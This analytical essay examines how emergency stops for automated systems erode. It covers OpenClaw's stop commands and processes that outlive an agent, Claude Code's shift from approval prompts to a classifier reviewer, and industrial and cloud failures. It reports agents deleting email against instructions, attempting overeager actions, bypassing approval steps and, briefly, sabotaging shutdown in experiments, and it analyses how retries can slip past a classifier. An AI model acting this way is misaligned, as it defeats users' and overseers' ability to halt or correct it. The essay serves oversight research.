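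By September, the list of stop words in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* had gained "halt" and lost "wait". OpenClaw gives no reason for removing "wait", but people often send it when they only want to add something, so it may have stopped runs they wanted to continue.

The message must still match a phrase exactly, so "stop deleting my email" would go to the model. The developers kept the rule strict because a looser one might abort the run when someone wrote "don't stop" or asked the agent to stop a newspaper subscription. A frightened person can still type something that is not on the list, however long it becomes.

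A stop button avoids the problem of wording, but it works only if the agent's software acts on the click. In the workplace chat service Slack, clicking Stop on an agent's session sends a notice to the agent's software, which has to end the work itself, according to Slack's *agent session stopped*. The status on the screen doesn't change automatically either. OpenClaw connected this button to the running work in its September release.

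The improved phrase check may also have introduced a fault. According to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a November update fixed stalls that occurred when the check processed a long run of punctuation. The February change is a likely source, since it added a search for punctuation at the end of the message. If a run of n marks is followed by a letter, such a search can start again from each mark in turn, which takes roughly n²/2 steps, or five billion for 100,000 marks. If this was the cause, a feature meant to catch "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" also made it possible for a single unusual message to freeze the program that listens for stop commands.

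### Work that outlives the main loop

After an agent stops choosing new actions, those it has already started may still be running. In early 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Background Exec and Process Tool*, OpenClaw moved any shell command still running after ten seconds to the background and let it run for up to 30 minutes. The script in the example above would have finished deleting well within that limit. A later version of the page, OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, adds that the limit can be switched off for a particular command.

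To end a background command, OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to run a kill command. This makes the stop depend on the model just when the user has most reason to distrust it. A separate chat command, `!stop`, kills background shell processes directly, but in March 2026 it turned out to do so too abruptly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026), a security advisory, explains that it ended processes instantly without first signalling them to shut down, so they had no chance to finish cleanly. OpenClaw's developers had already corrected this in one copy of the kill code, but `!stop` used another.

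Killing a command can also miss part of it. An agent usually starts a shell, which starts the program that does the work, and ending the shell does not necessarily end the program. OpenClaw's *PTY and Process Supervision Plan* (2026), dated a week before Yue's posts, describes changes that made cancellation and timeouts kill the whole family of processes. Developers of other agents have found the same fault:

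- In the coding agent Zoo Code, pressing Stop ended the shell but left its child commands running, as the contributor awschmeder (2026), in *fix(terminal): kill entire process group on Stop*, explained when proposing a repair.
- In PicoClaw, commands that had exceeded their time limit went on running in the background until a change by lunareed720 (2026) made the timeout kill their children too.
- In Google's Antigravity, one user found that "Stop Task" and "Cancel Task" had no visible effect on stuck tasks, and had to force-quit leftover processes by hand. The only evidence is this user's forum post, *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, and the processes seem to have wasted computing power rather than continued the agent's task.

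Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job, make the count harder. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* gives the default limits as five active children per agent and five levels of descent. Those two limits alone would permit a family of:

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents

Only eight sub-agents run at once by default, and other limits would probably take effect much earlier. Still, a stop that reached only the parent could leave a lot of work running, because a sub-agent can continue after its parent has finished or run out of time. Typing `/stop` in the parent's chat cancels the parent and all the sub-agents under it, and reports how many sub-agents stopped and how many did not. But a more basic abort request, which other software can send to OpenClaw, leaves the sub-agents running unless it specifies the run to abort.

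Scheduled tasks run separately from the conversation, so ending the conversation's current run leaves them scheduled. Closing the program may only postpone them. Willison notes that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, skips a scheduled task if its app is closed, then runs it automatically when the user reopens the app. OpenClaw had a related fault in "dreaming", a background job that organises the agent's memory. A November maintenance release listed by Releasebot fixed the fault so that dreaming jobs stayed disabled after someone stopped them.

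Credentials can last longer than the step that needed them. OpenClaw's cloud workers, remote machines on which its coding agents run, receive fresh credentials for each turn of the conversation. According to OpenClaw, issuing new credentials does not revoke tokens that background processes already hold. A leftover process could therefore keep changing a customer's code after its agent had stopped, until somebody revoked the token or it expired.

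Because work can continue in so many places, a user needs to know whether a stop has succeeded. With the September release, OpenClaw began reporting some kinds of task as cancelled only after the work had ended. The release also fixed a fault on Windows in which someone who stopped OpenClaw during start-up could be told it had stopped, then see it start anyway. For groups of sub-agents, though, OpenClaw still warns that acknowledging a stop does not mean every process has finished cleaning up.

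### From a toy inbox to a real one

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". She wrote that she had become overconfident because the workflow had been working on her toy inbox for weeks. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had gained her trust on small tasks.

Her trust grew gradually, but I would not call this drift in the stop path, because OpenClaw's stop words had not become less effective during those weeks and nobody had loosened the approval rule. The conditions changed in a single step, when Yue had the agent work on a much larger inbox. Her earlier successes were evidence that the model followed her instruction while that instruction was in its context, but not of what would happen after compaction. Rogers' risk-rating algorithm gave too much weight to earlier successes in much the same way. An agent that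 follows instructions for weeks also gives its user no occasion to learn which words stop it.

OpenClaw's later development looks more like drift. Killing the processes worked for Yue, but the developers have since made interrupted work harder to lose. According to OpenClaw, recently interrupted sub-agents resume from their saved conversations after a restart without a new prompt, even if someone killed the program too abruptly for it to record the shutdown. The September release also lets some interrupted main tasks continue. OpenClaw does not blindly repeat a command that was cut off, and it stops reviving a sub-agent after doing so repeatedly within a short time. These features are sensible for anyone whose computer restarts during a long job. But a user who kills OpenClaw to stop a sub-agent from deleting email, then restarts it a few minutes later, may find that the sub-agent has resumed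 its task.

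## Claude Code, 2025 to 2026, and the decline of step-by-step approval

Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email until she found a way to stop it. By contrast, Anthropic originally designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to pause until a person let it continue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent could read files without asking but needed approval for every file change and shell command.

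An approval prompt stops the agent by default. The user doesn't have to notice a problem, find a button or work out what to type, and if they have gone to bed, the agent waits. The user can also refuse a harmful command before it runs, which prevents all of its damage. The drawback is that the agent stops for everything, almost always when nothing is wrong.

By November 2026, new interactive sessions normally had a second model review the agent's actions in place of the user, and it let most of them go ahead.

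### How users wore down the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users who approve nearly all permission requests may still be reading them. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they review plans more carefully. But rejecting a plan is also how a user asks for changes to it, so the two rates are hard to compare.

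Users' settings are clearer evidence of the decline. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of them had written broad rules. 5% of active users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect because a Python script can delete files or start other programs. The share was growing by about a percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

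This is autonomy creep, and users cause most of it. Each rule saves a little time on the day someone writes it, then stays in force for later work its author never considered. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the manufacturer gave the automation its extra authority.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an independent study, examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

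*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of human programmers' changes fell, so a general lowering of standards cannot explain the rise. Growing trust might explain it, but software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

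### A second model as reviewer

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without review, since programmers can usually undo such edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Anthropic also withholds the output of earlier commands from the classifier, because that output might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

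The classifier blocks an action only if both passes object. This resembles the "both probes" rule at Taum Sauk, and in Anthropic's early tests it had the same effect of reducing false alarms and missing more real dangers:

| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
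| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions came from sessions in which Claude had tried to do more than an Anthropic employee wanted. Because there were only 52 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a code change is not permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

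Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and aimed it at those who would otherwise run with no checks. On 14 August 2026 it nevertheless made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that the default covered every plan by 12 November. Users can still switch back, and unattended runs launched from a script still begin in manual mode, which refuses anything not approved in advance.

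### 1,053 testers against the classifier

Anthropic's main justification was an experiment suggesting that few people check carefully. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

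The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, from which the rest follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier. Putting such a reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have added almost no protection.

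The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling to argue that, because people tire, a guard that consults them more often can be less safe.

The testers' figures give a rough idea of how. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, of which four are dangerous and evenly spread. A guard that asks about all 200 gets one dangerous action in front of a fresh reviewer and three in front of a tired one, who between them stop an average of:

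1 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32

A guard that asks about only the 20 most suspicious actions, and misses one of the dangerous four, does better:

3 × 0.17 = 0.51

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a good result let it remove prompts that its customers disliked. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a real database. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier better than the ambiguous actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Still, people working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers were to match the classifier's 89%.

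People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, while those who saw only the ten actions a model had flagged, including all seven overreaching ones, blocked 54%.

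Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, and the session lasted about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for much fatigue. The result therefore suggests that unclear prompts and long sessions partly explain why Anthropic's testers performed poorly. Setting rules in advance didn't help. A third group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, chose "ask me" 81% of the time, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

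### What the classifier cannot know

The classifier does far worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as deleting old files without being told whose. The classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-bounds actions and blocked 19 of the 52 acceptable ones. It blocked out-of-bounds actions only slightly more often than acceptable ones, and the difference could easily be chance. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of their own agents' out-of-bounds actions.

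The main cause was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier commands. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the Claude Code classifier's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the entire jobs with the rules stated, none attempted an out-of-bounds action.

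Users who approve actions manually know whose files they meant, but the classifier lacks this information. Users can supply it by stating limits in the conversation, which the classifier will enforce. But Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that compaction can remove such a limit, as apparently happened to Yue's. A "deny" rule in the settings avoids this problem.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so manual sessions may include more of the work in which a mistake does serious damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), for example, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when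 working on live infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Six months before it changed the default, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which gave a more hopeful account of what happens when people stop approving each step. The paper measured Claude Code's work in turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

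| Measure | Newer users, or autumn 2025 | Experienced users, or January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeded | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes |
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | little changed |

The first two rows compare users by experience, and the last two compare dates. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched to letting the agent run while they watched, and stepping in when necessary. In its view, oversight depends on people "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Anthropic argued that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

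The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks, because a longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If turns lasted one minute on average for new users and two for experienced users, then interrupting 5% and 9% of turns would mean 5 and 4.5 interruptions per 100 minutes, respectively. Most interruptions also weren't about danger. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

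*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source programmers agreed to share. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. One turn in 1,000 lasted almost an hour or more. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they pushed back in other ways, such as by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Most supervision therefore came after the agent had finished a step. That works well for code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

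Auto mode then made watching less necessary. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them occasionally, and one of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Someone who is asleep cannot intervene, so Anthropic's February argument does not cover this kind of use.

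In February, Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, and called these pauses an important kind of oversight. But according to Anthropic, auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them.

### Blocking an action and halting the agent

Refusing a command stops one action, while halting the agent stops everything it might do next. The original approval prompts did some of both, because the agent could not continue until the user answered. In auto mode, a classifier can block an action without halting the agent. Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the job. Anthropic instructs it to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

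This keeps a false alarm from ruining a long job, but it also gives a determined or confused agent more attempts. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, each independently. The chance that at least one of n different attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.83^n

That comes to 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. The real risk is probably lower, because Claude often chooses a safer route and the classifier may recognise a second version of the same idea. Even so, a good filter needs a limit on retries.

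In interactive sessions, auto mode goes back to asking the user after blocking three actions in a row, or twenty in total. Anthropic originally said that Claude Code would end an unattended run at a matching limit, since there is nobody to ask. It called the limits a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that kept trying after being blocked. But *Choose a permission mode*, a later page of Anthropic's documentation, explains that Claude Code now refuses only the individual action and lets an unattended run continue past the limit. The limit therefore no longer stops the runs in which a person is least likely to notice trouble. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change.

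The classifier also judges actions one at a time, so it may let through a harmful series of individually acceptable steps. Ordinary edits inside the project do not need its approval, though it can consider them when judging a later command. A user who realises that the whole job has gone wrong has to halt the agent directly. Ctrl+C is the ordinary interrupt in Anthropic's list of keyboard controls, but killing the session's background sub-agents takes a different combination, pressed twice within three seconds. Since May 2026, users have also been able to start sessions that run without an open terminal window. Anthropic explains that these sessions keep running even after the user closes the screen that lists them.

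### A lost stop or a better filter

The case for the classifier is strong for single commands that are plainly dangerous. The prompts had largely stopped working, and the classifier catches most of the dangerous commands that people were approving without scrutiny. Auto mode also sets aside the broad allow-rules that many users had written, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

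The gain is less clear for the people the new default affected most directly. Anyone who had already chosen a starting mode kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, so users who had set Claude Code to start without checks could carry on. Those who had left the original prompts in place moved to auto mode automatically. Some of them were presumably the careful reviewers for whom Anthropic had called auto mode a regression.

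Comparing catch rates also leaves out that approval prompts kept the agent from running for long with no one there. Even a user who approved 97% of prompts without reading them might notice that the agent had spent five minutes deleting things, and if the user left, the agent soon stopped. The prompts worked like the dead man's handle on some trains, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The classifier does not replace this function, but auto mode keeps a narrower default stop, since Claude Code blocks an action if the check returns no verdict.

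The August switch was a deliberate decision backed by published evidence, but the many smaller settings underneath it are more prone to drift. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares, among the blocked actions. According to Anthropic, one release shortly before auto mode became the default allowed routine pushes to the main branch, and a later one allowed pushes to almost any branch. Anthropic also tightened auto mode over the same months by adding many new blocks, including several against leaking data. But the looser rules on pushes arrived through version updates and release notes, and a programmer who began using auto mode in the spring could easily have missed them.

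## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table shows which of the five conditions of interruptibility each stop failed to meet. "Partly" marks a weakness that did not decide the outcome.

| Case | Reach | Obedience | Every copy | In time | Bearable cost | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk | | Partly | Partly | Failed | Failed | None of the four |
| Knight Capital | | | | Failed | | Speed |
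| Boeing 737 MAX | | | | Failed | Failed | Autonomy creep |
| Facebook | Failed | | | | | Dependency chains |
| AWS, 2025 | | | | Partly | | Redundancy |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | | | | Partly | | Speed |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Failed | | | | | Dependency chains |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | | | | | Failed | None of the four |
| OpenClaw | Failed | Unclear | | | | None of the four |
| Claude Code | | | | | Failed | Autonomy creep |

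Hardly any of these cases involve a system disobeying a command to stop, which is the usual worry about AI. The closest is Taum Sauk, where the program did not respond to one wet probe because a contractor had set it to require two. The rarity of disobedience in these cases offers little reassurance about AI agents, because most of the systems were conventional software with no disposition to resist, and some language models have sabotaged shutdown in experiments.

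The four pressures fit seven of the ten rows, but they leave out the one that mattered at Taum Sauk, where the emergency stop itself was a nuisance. The same irritation helped weaken Claude Code's approval prompts. In both cases, the stop first became too burdensome to tolerate, and people then weakened it in other ways.

### Eroded, missing or slow

Only three of these stops clearly eroded: the probes at Taum Sauk, the share count inside Knight's router, and Claude Code's prompts. Others had never existed. Knight had no limit that would automatically halt its trading, and Rogers' operations centre had no backup connection from another company.

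In the largest group of cases, a stop existed but was slow or faulty. Google's red button took half an hour to deliver. Cloudflare's kill switch crashed on a type of rule nobody had tried it on, OpenClaw's harness recognised only six words as commands to stop, and the 737 MAX's cutout switches disabled the pilots' electric trim along with the faulty system. AWS's switches worked, but its engineers took hours to use some of them.

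Facebook's out-of-band access cannot be classified because the company has never explained why it failed. Cloudflare's kill switch could also be grouped with the eroded stops if the company introduced "execute" rules after it built the switch.

### Four theories of drift

The best-known general account of drift is *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. It describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first the firm goes broke, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can accept, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers push away from the first boundary and workers push away from the second, so both tend to push towards the third. Day-to-day variation adds random movement, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of molecules in a gas.

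A small bias of this kind matters more the longer it lasts. Suppose each change to a stop strengthens or weakens it by one unit, and 60% of changes weaken it because people want to save money and effort. After 50 changes, the average stop has lost 10 units, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a few stops are still stronger than when they began. After 400 changes, the average loss is 80 units and the standard deviation is about 20, so almost every stop is weaker.

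Taum Sauk fits the direction of this model better than its pace. The contractor and the plant's staff made three deliberate changes to the high-level probes, and all three made the stop harder to trigger. Three coin tosses would all land the same way one time in four, so the email about avoiding nuisance trips is better evidence of a steady push than the run of changes. But the decisive change came sixteen days after the reservoir returned to service, which is too soon to fit the gradual migration the model describes.

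Rasmussen also argues that if one root cause were prevented, another would only trigger the accident later. But judging by the figures for Taum Sauk, leaving the probes at their original height would have prevented the accident, at least that night, because they would have stopped the pump in time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process after studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

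AmerenUE's staff did something similar in autumn 2005, when they found that the level sensors had come loose but kept pumping for more than two months. Rogers built the same habit into its risk-rating algorithm. But Vaughan's account applies only when people see a warning and explain it away, and nobody at Cloudflare seems to have had a warning about the kill switch, which had worked every time before.

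Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines how two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Two years of investigation had found no single culprit. Snook attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", the slow, steady separation of what people do from written procedure.

Claude Code's approval prompts are the closest example of practice departing from procedure. A person was supposed to review each command, but many users clicked through the prompts or wrote a rule to avoid them. Similarly, AWS's code for updating DNS records gradually departed from a sound design. The other cases often involved no such departure. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting its router, and Cloudflare's engineers were following their procedure exactly when they caused the December outage.

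The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey apply this idea to the shootdown that Snook studied, looking for inadequate control at each level of the organisation. Leveson argues that a system can become dangerous when one part changes and the parts that relied on it do not, even if every part still works as its designers intended.

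This theory fits the most cases:

- The wall at Taum Sauk sank by about a foot, but the operators kept filling to the same number.
- Boeing raised MCAS's low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees and kept a safety rating based on the earlier design.
- Knight moved its share count to another part of the code and left Power Peg where it was.
- Amazon's S3 grew enormously, while the procedure for restarting it went unused.

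Leveson's model applies to the 737 MAX because it covers changes during design, while Rasmussen's mainly describes people operating a system. Its breadth is also a weakness, since almost any engineering change alters one part and leaves others alone. The theory therefore explains a particular failure only when someone can name the assumption that stopped being true and the part that still relied on it. Investigators could do that in all four of these examples.

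### Daily costs and rare benefits

The same mechanism underlies these theories. People see every day how stops reduce output or interrupt work, but they notice the lack of a stop only in an emergency. Rasmussen adds that when a plant has several layers of protection, the failure of one has no visible effect because the others still hold. These layers are therefore likely to decay wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

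Suppose an emergency stop fires needlessly ten times a year, at $5,000 each time. Once a century, on average, it prevents a $50 million disaster. The stop costs $50,000 a year and saves an average of $500,000, so the firm should keep it. But a manager who runs the plant for five years sees 50 needless stops and has about a 95% chance of never seeing the disaster:

0.99^5 ≈ 0.95

If 100 such managers each disabled the stop, about 95 of them would each save $250,000 and have nothing to regret. Their successors would look at those 95 cases and conclude that the stop was unnecessary.

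The same arithmetic explains why firms do not feel the need for a stop they never built. Knight traded for years without an automatic exposure limit, and every uneventful day seemed to confirm that it did not need one.

Software makes such gaps easy to overlook. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects 22 incidents from a single AI agent system over about eight weeks. In each, something was failing while every automated indicator showed no problem. Often the failure came from a combination of conditions that had each been present for a long time without causing harm. The collection includes only silent failures, so it cannot show what share of all failures are silent, but 22 in eight weeks is a lot for one system.

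### Evidence from larger samples

Machine guards provide the best evidence on how often people disable safeguards. Many guards contain an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. A worker who bridges the switch disables that stop. German accident insurers suspected that this was common but had no reliable figures, according to *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006).

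Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth used two questionnaires for *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006). In the short one, 940 people, mainly safety specialists, gave estimates for metalworking firms. They estimated that workers had permanently bypassed 14% of protective devices and temporarily bypassed another 23%, or 37% in all. Inspectors completed the longer one on 202 actual cases, with answers from the machines' operators. Bypassing was also widespread on newer machines, as KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) points out, so wear and age cannot be the main cause.

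A follow-up survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022 gave a lower figure, but the evidence for a decline is weak. Respondents to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and 57.3% thought the problem had declined over ten years. However, the first survey counted devices in metalworking, while the second counted machines across many industries. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the first survey, the later estimate was 39.6%.

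Managers' attitudes seem to matter. Where managers tolerated bypassing, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Half the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of the bypassing. The percentages are estimates from people the surveyors reached through trade fairs, seminars and social media, and a firm with many awkward machines may have both more bypassing and more tolerant managers. But the survey did not start from accidents, so it is a useful check on conclusions drawn from disasters.

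The closest equivalent to an emergency stop in software is error handling, the code that runs only when something has gone wrong. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) covers a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many computers. In 48 of the 198, all or most users lost service or data. Two inspectors examined each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

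Of those 48 catastrophic failures, 92% happened because the software detected a survivable error and then mishandled it. In 35%, the mistake was trivial. Some error handlers were empty or only logged the error, some shut down the whole cluster in response to almost any problem, and some still contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". In another 23%, basic testing or a more careful review would have found the fault.

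Three of the 2025 outages followed this pattern. Google's quota check had no code for a blank field, AWS's updater could not handle a missing plan, and Cloudflare's kill switch led the program to look for a record that did not exist.

A handler marked "TODO" was presumably never finished, which suggests omission more than drift. But Yuan and colleagues did not study how old the faulty code was, so their results don't show how many of the other handlers were once adequate. Also, nearly half of the catastrophic failures in their study came from one database, HBase. A study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Mytton quotes, found missing or incorrect handling of component failures in 31% of incidents caused by bugs. That sample was not limited to catastrophes, so the two percentages are compatible.

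*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news stories and company reports to study 597 outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. Services with many spare parts still went down because a spare helps only if the system detects the failure, switches over correctly and has a backup that works. Many outages began with a flaw in one of these steps. Services of every age had outages, but this does not settle whether old safeguards decay, because older services also tend to be larger and attract more press.

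People often have to step in when automation plays a part in a software incident. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed 189 reports of such incidents, drawn from a collection of more than 10,000, and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them.

The newest studies cover AI. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, economic and informational harms mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while AI agents and physical harms mostly lacked the technical means. This suggests that for agents, missing stops are a bigger problem than eroded ones, though the coding does not trace how each system changed over time.

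*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines public reports of people using the recovery features of AI agents in real work. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and ten were unclear. In 22 of the reports, the feature was human approval or interruption, which led to a full recovery in seven cases and failed in nine. Some interruptions ended runaway loops, but in other cases the agent bypassed the approval step or the user approved something destructive.

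### Objections to the drift explanation

Incident reports leave out stops that worked, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 plants have weakened stops, and each plant has a 1% chance of an emergency each year. A weakened stop fails half the time and a sound one fails 1% of the time. The expected number of accidents a year is:

weakened: 300 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.5

sound: 700 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.07

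An investigator who studied only the accidents would find a weakened stop in about 96% of them. But 70% of plants have sound stops, and only one in 200 plants with weakened stops has an accident in a given year.

Companies also filter the evidence by choosing what to publish. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found no stated cause for almost 46% of the Microsoft and Google outages it examined, and Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) praised the quality of AWS's reports but left the company out of its dataset because it had published only 17. Hapuarachchi's results are skewed the other way, towards failure, because 98 of the 128 reports rest entirely on complaints in public bug trackers.

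The cases can show how stops fail but not how often. The German surveys partly make up for this because they covered machines in general. Yuan and colleagues sampled at random instead of picking famous disasters, but their sample still contains only failures.

Hindsight causes a different problem, because once a dam has broken, every earlier change that weakened its protection looks like a step towards the breach, and changes that strengthened it are forgotten. An honest history has to include both kinds of change. At Taum Sauk, staff lowered the water level for normal shutdown by two feet in October 2005, which added protection. Anthropic likewise added many blocks to Claude Code's auto mode in the same months that it loosened the rules on pushing code.

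We should also consider what would have happened without each change. The mistyped tag at Taum Sauk, for example, had no effect on the disaster, even though it sounds damning.

"Drift" is loose enough to fit anything unless it is defined strictly, so a case counts here only if a stop once worked and at least two reasonable changes weakened it. Claude Code's prompts meet this definition. Taum Sauk does too, but it would not if the definition also required that no single change was enough to defeat the stop, because the probes' height alone was enough. Knight's share count does not qualify, because one change in 2005 disabled it. Neither does the 737 MAX, because its cutout was already inadequate when the aircraft left the factory. On this evidence, drift is real but explains a minority of the cases.

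Some decisions to weaken a safeguard were also sensible. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had operating modes that workers could not use without bypassing a safeguard. A worker who has to watch a tool closely to find a fault may have no other way to do the job. Claude Code's users had a similar excuse for dismissing prompts, because the prompts were almost always about harmless commands.

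Whether weakening a stop is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. The earlier figures for two probes at a reservoir provide an example. Requiring both probes instead of either one raised the chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50, and cut false stops from about one storm in ten to one in 400. Suppose the reservoir has ten storms a year, needs its emergency stop once in ten years, and would lose $100 million if the stop failed. The change then adds an average loss of:

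0.1 × (0.0199 − 0.0001) × $100 million ≈ $198,000 a year

It prevents about 0.95 false stops a year, so it saves money only if each false stop costs more than about $208,000. Adding a third probe and requiring any two to agree prevents nearly as many false stops and adds an average loss of only about $2,000 a year. Ignoring the price of the probe, this saves money if a false stop costs more than about $2,200. A plant could therefore be right to want fewer false stops but choose a bad way to reduce them.

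### Stops that last

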